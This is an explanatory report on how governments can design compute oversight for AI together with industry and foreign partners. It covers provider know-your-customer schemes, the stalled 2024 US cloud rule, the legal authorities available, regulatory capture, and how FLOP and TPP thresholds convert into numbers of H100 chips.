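# Designing AI compute oversight with industry and winning other countries' agreement to it

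## What compute oversight is and whose help it needs

Compute oversight is the set of rules and tools a government uses to learn who is using large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and, where the law allows, to restrict that use. In this field, "compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model. Governments focus on compute because it requires physical chips that someone has to make, buy and keep in a building, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone with a copy can send or duplicate.

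Private companies design those chips, manufacture them, house them and rent them out, often in a different country from the government that wants to know about them. Oversight therefore consists mostly of getting other people to share what they know or act on it.

Training is the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips at once. Running one copy may take a few dozen, though a popular service runs a great many copies. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A threshold, meaning the amount of compute above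 which a legal duty applies, can use either measure.

In cloud rental, a company keeps chips in its own data centre and sells time on them over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do this, as do the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. All of these are compute providers, a term that can also include a firm such as Meta that mostly supplies compute to itself.

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries, buyers or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. BIS used to advise that they did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's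 remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends the controls to some foreign data centres that rent compute to companies from China and other restricted countries.

### Why compute can be overseen

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute oversight, which rests on four properties. First, large installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023) draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling, and the building needs permits and a power connection. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, most crudely by unplugging it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Third, chips can be counted and their speeds are known. Fourth, few firms make them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC alone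 produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

These properties hold best for the systems that use the most compute. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, so the few developers at the frontier were also the heaviest users. The case is weaker where less compute is used. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models are dangerous and need little compute, that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires, and that training spread thinly over many sites would be harder to spot. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, so somebody has to ask the operator.

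### One chip, and who knows what about it

A chip's designer, such as Nvidia, knows its speed and serial number, and an advanced chip carries a unique cryptographic key that can identify it electronically. The manufacturer, such as TSMC, knows which designer ordered the chips and how many it made, but it may not know whom the designer is working for. In 2024 TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding chips it had made inside a processor from Huawei, a company under strict US export controls, as GZERO Media reported in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further due diligence for manufacturers and for the firms that package and test chips. Manufacturers now also send the bureau quarterly reports with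 identity details on certain designers.

The chip then goes to a server maker such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, which mounts it with others in a machine that has its own label and serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways the final customer can buy: from the designer, from the server maker, or from a reseller that has bought through a distributor. There are only a few big distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world. Each seller knows its own buyer, the quantity and the delivery address.

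Before a server leaves the United States, the exporter must file the shipment details electronically, so the government has its own record of the export. But BIS holds only a running total of shipments, and US rules do not generally require the buyer to keep an inventory of which chips are still on site. The exception is a class of pre-approved foreign data centres, which must keep such an inventory and report twice a year.

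Once a server is installed, the data-centre operator knows more than anyone else about where it is, when it is on and how much power it draws. The host country's government can also obtain some of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

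An operator that rents out its chips also gains information about the customer and how they use the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) has the best inventory of this information, based on interviews with providers and a reading of their privacy policies. A provider has the customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, some of which a determined customer can fake. It also knows the number and type of chips and the hours of use, which a customer can hardly falsify because the provider bills for them. It usually has data on power consumption and the traffic between machines, which it monitors to keep the cluster healthy. Cloud services are designed so that the provider does not normally see the customer's code or data.

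Purpose is therefore the hardest thing for a provider to verify, because it has at most the customer's word and some indirect signs. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet, so a provider could probably distinguish it from running a finished model. In one experiment, software told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to a working data centre, where some customers would try to disguise what they do and a 5 per cent error rate could mean false reports to a regulator.

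Companies that sell computing hardware have traditionally known nothing about the people who rent it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has begun to change this. Its January 2026 rule on remote access requires applicants for certain export licences to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Suppliers are also expected to obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

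The chip is hardest to trace if its owner resells it. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does with the chip only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it, that is, to move it to someone not authorised to have it. They may not deliberately ignore warning signs, but they have no general duty to track the chip. A Mumbai pharmaceutical company reportedly sold more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s to Russian companies in five months of 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data cited by GZERO Media. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that tracks illicit networks, finds that enforcement gaps remain around intermediaries even though BIS expects exporters to trace end users.

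Paper records can fail even where they exist. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to count, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

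The number of chips that go missing this way is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, added up the allegations and got a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (chips counted by their power relative to one H100) by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the compute it estimates China had imported legally or produced itself. Some allegations are probably false or inflated, and other cases never came to light, so the total is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

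### What a compute provider could do

Banks already do part of a regulator's work by checking customers and reporting suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do something similar, in four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects what its customers build, for instance by keeping thieves away from the files that contain a trained model.
- As a record keeper, it stores facts such as each customer's compute use, so that investigators can work out who trained a model that later caused harm.
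- As a verifier, it checks what customers claim. A developer might say it is training several small models, none big enough to report, and the provider would compare that with the actual pattern of use.
- As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off access, for example to a developer that lacks a licence the law requires.

Providers are more ready for some of these roles than others. They already keep the records and can close an account today. Ordinary security stops opportunistic thieves but almost certainly does not stop state-backed hackers. Unless techniques still in development succeed, providers cannot check the details of a customer's work, such as which data went into a model, without seeing confidential material.

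Some compute providers would be checking themselves or a partner. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues expect unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports in these cases, so they suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

Egan and Heim (2023) outlined a full scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, three years before the remote-access rule, when US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips. They based it on the "know-your-customer" (KYC) duty of banks, which must identify and verify a customer and its owners before serving it. They proposed that the US government set a threshold in total FLOP, high enough to catch only the developers of the most advanced models,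 and review it regularly with industry. Above the threshold, providers would verify customers, keep records and report customers that fitted a high-risk profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and penalise providers that ignored it, while American diplomats persuaded other countries to adopt compatible rules. Egan and Heim called for "genuine co-design with industry and experts". In co-design, government and the regulated firms work out the requirements together before they become binding, but government makes the final decision. The proposal is now useful mainly as a checklist of the parts a scheme needs.

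### Dependence on firms and on other countries

Egan and Heim emphasize industry's role because, as the chip's journey shows, firms hold nearly every fact a regulator would want. Firms also know what those facts mean. The pattern that reveals a training run changes as algorithms and hardware change, and the engineers who operate the clusters will notice first. A government that writes the rules alone may demand data nobody can produce, or overlook data that every billing system already holds. But because firms know more than officials, it is hard for officials to tell whether a firm that says "that can't be done" is being honest or protecting its own interests. Egan and Heim saw this danger and wanted outside researchers involved to guard against regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer their regulator.

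Compute oversight needs other countries' help because the chips are there. US export law applies to a foreign reseller on paper, but American officials generally need the host government's cooperation to inspect its books or warehouse. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* (2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

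Strict rules in one country may also drive customers and providers to laxer ones, since a customer can rent a chip from another continent. Heim and colleagues compare this with Ireland's use of low corporate tax to attract multinationals. The risk is smaller with customers who want tens of thousands of the newest chips than with those who want a few hundred, because few places can supply so many as long as the United States and its allies control the supply. That control could erode as rivals build their own chips.

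### Two different aims

A government may want to know who is using large amounts of compute for two reasons. It may want to keep compute away from adversaries, such as a rival's armed forces, or to watch for dangerous AI development anywhere, including at home. Egan and Heim meant their scheme to serve both aims, and Avellar and Grunewald expect that methods built for export controls could later help to monitor an international agreement on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how far the safety aim can extend. It proposes a treaty under which authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, including both Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers, partly to rule out secret state projects.

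Keeping compute from adversaries and watching for dangerous development use many of the same tools, but the politics differ. The first depends on who the customer is and who owns it. A cloud company loses some foreign business, perhaps to a less scrupulous competitor, while its domestic customers notice little. The second depends on how much compute a customer uses and for what, whatever its nationality, so the company reports on its biggest domestic clients or on its own laboratory.

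Governments divide along similar lines. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected Japan to respond more to the security argument than to public safety. Japan had already worked with Washington to limit China's access to chipmaking technology, but it saw no need for more AI regulation. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and they thought customer checks could build on its existing concern with safety. This difference between governments remains. A country whose data centres rely on Chinese tenants loses income directly under a scheme aimed at China. China has no reason to join such a scheme, whereas a safety scheme without China would leave out one of the main places where advanced AI is built.

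## Organising the joint design: who takes part, under what authority, in what order

A government has to choose between these aims, or at least rank them, before it asks companies to help with the design. It must then find a legal authority, choose the participants, exchange technical facts with them in confidence, write a draft, test the draft with volunteers, publish it for comment, decide, and later review the decision. Officials can run some of these steps at the same time, but a mistake about the aim or the authority affects every later step.

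The fullest public record of an attempt at joint design is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2024. It would have made US cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models that could help with hacking. BIS received 522 comments, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The proposal then stalled.

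### Fixing the aim

Executive orders from two presidents gave the 2024 proposal too many aims. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists three. President Trump's order of January 2021 was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. It followed the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia got into government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. By 2024 officials also wanted to catch Chinese firms renting chips they could not legally buy, and to see who was training the most powerful models. President Biden's order of October 2023 had added a duty to report large training runs by foreigners.

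A rule against hackers has to cover nearly every cloud account, because a hacker needs only one cheap server for a few days, while a rule for finding companies that train frontier models can exempt almost everyone, since that training takes thousands of chips for months. BIS put both into one text with a broad definition of cloud infrastructure that included proxy services and content delivery networks.

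CCIA, a computer-industry association, and ten other trade groups asked BIS for two separate rules in a joint letter (CCIA 2024). BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, made the same request (BSA 2024). BSA also accepted that customer checks could play an important role if they covered only the most capable models. BIS might therefore have won some industry support for a narrow AI rule if it had proposed that rule separately from the broad one.

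In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested a different remedy, a single scheme with two tiers. Every cloud customer would get a light check, and only those above a compute threshold would get a full one. This would spare providers from running two systems, but with separate rules, the failure of one does not cause the other to fail.

### Finding the legal authority

Both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1970s law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. A president can use it quickly, but that use is easy to challenge. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, doubted that the act covers transactions entirely among Americans or the transmission of information. Allison and Triolo worried more broadly that if a court ruled against an overly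 broad use of IEEPA, the ruling could damage the sanctions system, which is built on the same law.

BIS's proposal also may have conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BIS wanted to collect names, payment details and internet addresses routinely. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group that supported the proposal's goal, argued that a general emergency power cannot override such a specific statute, and BSA also saw a conflict. BIS did not issue a final rule, so no court had to decide the question.

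The center had no legal objection to making providers keep records, though, only to making them submit them. A scheme could leave the records with the provider and let officials subpoena them when they have a reason. That works for investigating a harm that has already happened, but it is much weaker as an early warning because officials must already suspect someone before they can ask. BSA proposed instead that foreign customers report their own large training runs to the US government, with the provider only checking that a notification exists. This would avoid the conflict and shift most of the work from cloud companies to their customers.

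Export-control law is another possible basis, and the one BIS used for the remote-access rule. Congress exempted most export-control rule-making from the normal duty to consult first, so these rules can take effect immediately. But WilmerHale points out that BIS earlier backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate remote access. A company challenging the rule in court can cite that history.

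These powers all depend on a foreign customer or destination, so none suits a scheme for monitoring AI development at home. Biden's order instead used the Defense Production Act to make American developers and owners of large computing clusters report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. An executive order can start a scheme within months, but providers have little reason to invest in a reporting system that the next president may abolish. A statute takes longer but can do things no order can, such as amend the Stored Communications Act and provide a secure legal basis for covering a company's use of its own chips.

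### Choosing who takes part

The new Commerce Department unit that Egan and Heim proposed would draw on BIS, the government's standards institute, and FinCEN, the Treasury office that polices customer checks at banks, and it would work with the Defense and State Departments. With a single lead agency, companies would deal with one office and one set of secrecy rules, but they would also have only one office to lobby. Several agencies together know more and are harder to win over, but they may disagree. BIS issued the remote-access rule, for example, but according to its announcement the rule was the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The best arrangement is probably one lead agency with a written duty to consult the others, provided the lead agency believes in the scheme it must enforce.

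The largest cloud companies will take part whether or not anyone invites them, and they disagree with each other. Microsoft had called for customer checks on advanced AI by 2023. Amazon Web Services told the Commerce Department that the 2024 proposal could drive customers to foreign providers and to less secure equipment of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). NetChoice (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, complained in its comments about the government's dependence on Microsoft and Microsoft's security breaches. Officials who consult only one of these firms will get its commercial position mixed in with its engineering advice.

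Smaller providers have a different problem. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that firms without large legal departments would operate in constant uncertainty, because the proposal set no clear standard for an adequate check. A fixed compliance cost that Amazon would hardly notice might close a small host, so large firms can sometimes accept a strict rule more easily than they can accept competition. Neoclouds also need their own seat, because they compete by getting customers running quickly and Nvidia is both a supplier to and an investor in several of them.

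Server makers want their duty to end at delivery, whereas a cloud company would like the manufacturer to share the blame if a customer turns out to be a front. AI developers are the customers being monitored. They know best what a training run looks like from outside and how someone might disguise one. They also have trade secrets to protect, and may prefer reporting directly to a government over having a cloud company, possibly a rival in AI, report on them.

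Privacy groups notice problems that officials and firms have little reason to look for. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that a provider could not separate foreigners from Americans without asking for something like a passport, since foreign visitors can also get US driving licences. Providers would then keep copies of these documents, including those of journalists and dissidents, to satisfy auditors. The center asked BIS to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after verifying that someone was American. The cloud companies, whose comments were mostly about cost and competition, had less reason to think of this inexpensive fix.

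Independent researchers take part to test claims that something is technically impossible. They need access to real data from providers and should preferably take no funding from them.

Officials usually consult partner governments last, after the text is public, which is a mistake if the scheme needs their cooperation. Foreign business was already involved in 2024, when Japanese and German industry bodies signed the joint letter asking BIS to limit the AI reports to countries of concern. A group of French experts had meanwhile warned President Macron that the American plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance", according to Allison and Triolo. They proposed that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. BSA suggested much the same. An American draft built on that principle would be very different from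 one that sends every report to Washington, so officials need to hear the idea before they start writing.

### Exchanging facts and writing the draft

Companies will not put their customers' usage patterns or the weaknesses of their fraud checks in a public filing. In 2024, BIS let commenters mark material as confidential if they also supplied a public summary, which protects written submissions but leaves little room for discussion. Joint design needs meetings in which engineers can show officials what a cluster's records contain, under an agreement on who may see the material and whether enforcement staff may use it. Unless the agreement covers enforcement use, a provider has good reason to describe its own failures vaguely.

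Such an exchange could settle disputes like the one over cost. BIS estimated that a customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Neither estimate is very informative about frontier AI. Few small cloud accounts would need a review as full as a bank's. A customer renting thousands of chips might well need one, but $4,500 is negligible next to the tens of millions of dollars that customer is spending. Confidential data on ten providers' actual costs, broken down by customer size, would have been more useful than either estimate.

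Competition law complicates these meetings. Providers would have to share information about customers to catch one who splits a project among several of them, but rivals who do this risk an antitrust case. Egan and Heim asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance, as the agencies had done for companies sharing information on cyber threats.

A standing advisory committee can do this work in closed meetings, where members speak more freely. American law requires such committees to have a balanced membership, but that is hard to achieve when one side has most of the knowledge. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives who advise the president, concluded in September 2023 that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American servers. The joint letter, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition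 and BSA all cited its report when opposing or commenting on the 2024 proposal. The finding may be right, but it is still industry's own view, and officials should not treat it as independent support for industry's comments. Closed meetings are best for establishing facts, but open comment is a better way to decide what to do about them.

Government should write the draft itself, but it helps to ask for views first, as BIS did for the identity-check half of its 2024 proposal. It asked in September 2021 and received 21 comments. In response, it dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers and left out foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It also offered an exemption to providers that follow good security practice, which many commenters had wanted.

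The AI reporting duty came later and had no such round. BIS drafted it to cover the customer's training practices and cybersecurity, including break-ins in which someone might have stolen a model. According to BSA's response and the joint letter, providers generally do not have this information, and in some cases their contracts forbid them to look. BIS would have learned this from a few conversations with providers before drafting.

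### Testing the draft with volunteers

A voluntary pilot shows how many honest customers a check would flag by mistake and how much staff time it takes. But volunteers tend to be the best-prepared companies, so a pilot will understate the burden on others, and officials will learn little from it about firms that want to evade the check. A pilot also delays a mandatory check, and some participants may want the delay more than the results. Making the check mandatory immediately makes sense if chips are already reaching the wrong people and the check is simple. Otherwise, a short pilot is better, with a published date on which the check becomes mandatory regardless of what the volunteers say.

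The exemption in the 2024 proposal came nearest to this. A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of its servers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a non-profit, studied how a consortium of companies might run one. It asked BIS to specify the minimum contents, give companies time to set a programme up, and guarantee a fair procedure before revoking approval. Kelly and Saade, in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, later worked out a design after a year of discussions with cloud providers. It included federated learning, which lets companies train a shared detection model without pooling their data.

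This is real co-design, but it changed the original aim. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour may stop hackers better than checking their identity documents. However, it does not tell a government who is training a large model, because a large training run is not abuse and would not trigger an alert.

The chemical industry is the best historical example of firms testing a control scheme before it bound them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans a class of weapons whose ingredients also go into pesticides, plastics and ink, so its inspectors have to visit ordinary commercial plants. Companies feared that these inspections would expose their formulas. In the late 1980s, during the talks in Geneva, several governments held trial inspections at civilian plants with the owners' cooperation. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference of governments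 and chemical companies in Canberra. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for years.

The result was a treaty with an annex on confidential information. Inspectors may collect only what they need, in the least intrusive way that works. When an inspection follows another country's accusation, a procedure called managed access lets the host cover equipment or switch off screens, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals have agreements setting out in advance how a visit will go. The trials gave negotiators worked examples to argue from, and the American association went on to lobby the Senate for ratification. But managed access owed at least as much to defence ministries as to companies, and Britain in particular had tried it out at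 military sites.

Compute providers could copy the method, for instance by letting a mock inspector try to establish from billing and network records whether a cluster had trained a model of a given size. But their incentives differ from those of the chemical companies, which had no wish to sell nerve gas. The treaty also limits trade with countries outside it, so the American chemical industry stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. Compute oversight, by contrast, may restrict sales of the industry's main product to some of its largest customers. The physical evidence is also poorer, because a cluster that has trained a dangerous model looks exactly like one that has not, whereas a banned chemical leaves traces in a pipe. The chemical talks also took more than a decade. Compute oversight has the advantage that only a few dozen firms matter, instead of thousands of plants.

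### Comment, decision and review

A government should expect few surprises by the time it publishes a draft. BIS still had basic questions in 2024. It asked whether providers could tell foreign customers from American ones with the data it proposed to collect, whether it should demand audits or approve each company's programme itself, and whether small resellers would struggle. It also asked whether customers should be allowed to start work before the provider had finished checking them. BSA said yes, arguing that customers made to wait would go to foreign competitors.

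The most common objection to the identity checks was that they would not work, since criminals lie about who they are. This is a good argument against the half of the rule aimed at hackers, who might rent a server for an afternoon with a stolen credit card, but it is much less persuasive about large AI customers. Egan and Heim note that orders of that size usually go through a sales team, and providers may already look into these customers to be sure of getting paid. A front company with genuine papers could still pass the checks.

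Objections about privacy and penalties were easier to meet, because BIS could have conceded both points in a final rule without defeating its purpose. BIS wanted providers to keep foreign customers' data for two years after an account closed. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought this was disproportionate and conflicted with European data-protection law, and BSA proposed 90 days instead. BSA also opposed criminal penalties, which ran up to 20 years in prison.

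BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, although Allison and Triolo reported that officials meant to finish by the end of 2024, and Akin Gump also expected them to go ahead. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. The comments may have contributed, as industry resistance had already stalled the first attempt early in Biden's term, but the change of administration would have been enough to stop the AI half of the rule. The identity checks could in principle come back, because Trump's 2021 order drew on a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015, and the president extended that emergency again in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled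 Activities* (2026).

A government in a hurry can issue a rule first and consult afterwards. The National Law Review reports that the remote-access rule took effect on publication, with comments open until 19 January 2027. This stops customers from rushing to sign contracts before a deadline. But companies then discover errors in the rule when they are already liable under it, and officials find it harder to give up a rule in force than a draft.

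The review needs a fixed date and a list of what to measure, such as the number of customers reported, how many reports led to action, and what the checks cost. It also needs a quick way to change technical details. BIS planned to define "large AI model" in separate notices that it could update as technology changed. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that these notices would bind companies without giving them a chance to comment first. Both concerns are reasonable, and a comment period of two or three weeks for technical updates would partly address both.

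### Guarding against capture

Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 shows how a firm can benefit when officials depend on firms for facts. The bill, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Supporters said American customers were having to wait. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. The company's order book could have settled the dispute, but outsiders could not see it.

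The Senate passed the measure that October as part of its annual defence bill, but the final law in December left it out. Nvidia had lobbied hard against it, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did so in person in Washington. The White House also opposed it, so it is unclear how much the lobbying achieved. Amazon and Microsoft supported the measure because it would have given them, as American buyers, priority for chips. Splits like this are useful to a regulator because when a chip maker says that a requirement is impossible, its largest customers may have both the knowledge and the motive to disagree.

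A regulator can be captured without a lobbying campaign, when officials accept a firm's estimate because they have no other, or soften a rule because the only engineers they speak to dislike it. The most direct protection is to employ people who have run large clusters. For a sense of scale, Egan and Heim report that the 2024 federal budget provided $229 million for FinCEN, including funding for 350 staff. A compute scheme would supervise far fewer companies and could manage with a fraction of that. Paying enough to attract such engineers is difficult. So is keeping them from returning to the firms they supervised, which is a reason to impose a waiting period.

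Outside reviewers can check the staff's work. Besides researchers, Egan and Heim suggested regulators from places with more experience of AI rules, such as the European Union. But many AI researchers get their computing time or part of their income from the companies concerned, so reviewers should have to declare any such support.

Finally, the agency can publish its reasons for each requirement, including who asked for a change and on what evidence. BIS did some of this in 2024, when it explained that it had dropped national identification numbers because public feedback had persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. BIS did not say in that explanation whose feedback this was or whether anyone had measured the burden, so readers cannot tell whether it had learned something new or only given in to pressure.

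## Setting the threshold that triggers oversight

The threshold determines how many customers a scheme covers and what the checks cost, and officials need industry's figures to set it well. They can base it on the total computing, in FLOP, that a customer has used or a developer has put into a model. Alternatively, they can base it on the capacity a customer can reach at any moment, for which US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed.

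### The arithmetic

The official definition of TPP, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), starts from how many trillion times a second a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. It counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, then multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits. Chip makers' datasheets already count both operations, so the formula comes down to:

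TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, this figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. The US definition uses the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP stays the same.

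For a group of chips, the US licensing rules reproduced by CustomsMobile simply add up the TPP of each one. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s. (The figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA took from TechCrunch is the same calculation, rounded.)

Converting this capacity into a total requires two more quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

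Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they reach only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. If utilisation is 40 per cent, though real jobs vary, the 758 chips perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁶ in 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the US limit.

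The US limit therefore covers customers much smaller than a leading AI laboratory. This fits the purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which targets computing power for running advanced models as well as training them.

### What a provider can observe

Before the work begins, a provider knows how many chips a customer will get and of what type, so it can apply a capacity threshold when it signs the contract. But such a threshold doesn't account for how long the customer uses the chips. A customer with 757 H100s stays under the US limit however many years it keeps them, while someone who rents 40,000 for an hour goes far over it but performs less than 10²³ FLOP.

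Egan and Heim preferred a threshold in total FLOP, arguing that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP. But customers pay for the time they reserve, whether the chips are busy or idle, so a bill gives only the most FLOP a customer could have performed. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, but would take only 28 million at 100 per cent.

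Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, to give the provider time to check the customer. If the check isn't finished when the customer reaches 100 per cent, the provider can cut off access. If the provider assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the warnings come at 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. The developer with 32,500 chips would reach those points on days 45 and 72 of a 90-day run.

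The warnings also leave room for error. A customer whose chips ran at 50 per cent would reach 10²⁶ at about 56 million chip-hours, just as the second warning came. One that trained with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, would reach it at 35 million if the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed. A regulator that wanted to miss nobody could use the 28-million figure for 16-bit work, but it would then flag many customers who had done less than half of 10²⁶. Either way, the rule should state the conversion for each type of chip, because otherwise each provider will choose its own.

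The rule also needs a period over which to count compute. A company that rents 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot will pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about four years without training anything. A customer that is training a model also uses compute for experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use is two to four times that of the final training run. A threshold on a customer's total use is therefore stricter than the same threshold applied to a single model.

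Developers can calculate the FLOP used to train a model more directly. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the same figure from RTR, the Austrian regulator. A cloud provider normally doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens.

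Capacity is the better trigger for keeping compute from an adversary, because the provider can refuse access before the work starts. Total use is more relevant for monitoring dangerous AI development, but a provider could also apply a high capacity threshold to identify the obvious cases on the first day.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU AI Act has two thresholds, and both put duties on the model's developer, not on the cloud company. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video (The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest this with evidence of what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines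 on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can designate other models. The EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026, but not these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The table converts the main thresholds into H100s, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Rule | Threshold | In H100s | Who has the duty | What it triggers |
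|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP in training | 70,000 chip-hours | Developer | Technical documentation, copyright compliance |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | 7 million chip-hours | Developer | Notice to the EU's AI Office, risk assessment, adversarial testing, security, incident reports |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ operations in training | 70 million chip-hours | Developer | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for the largest firms |
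| US outbound investment rules | 10²⁵ operations in training | 7 million chip-hours | US investor | Ban on certain investments in Chinese AI developers |
| US chip controls | 4,800 TPP per chip | A third of one chip | Exporter | Licence for China and other listed destinations |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP in total | 758 chips | Exporter or foreign data centre | Licence to serve companies from China and other restricted countries |

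Three of these rules require developers to report on themselves. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers verify every customer above a set amount of compute and report the high-risk ones, which none of these rules requires. Their threshold would have started at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

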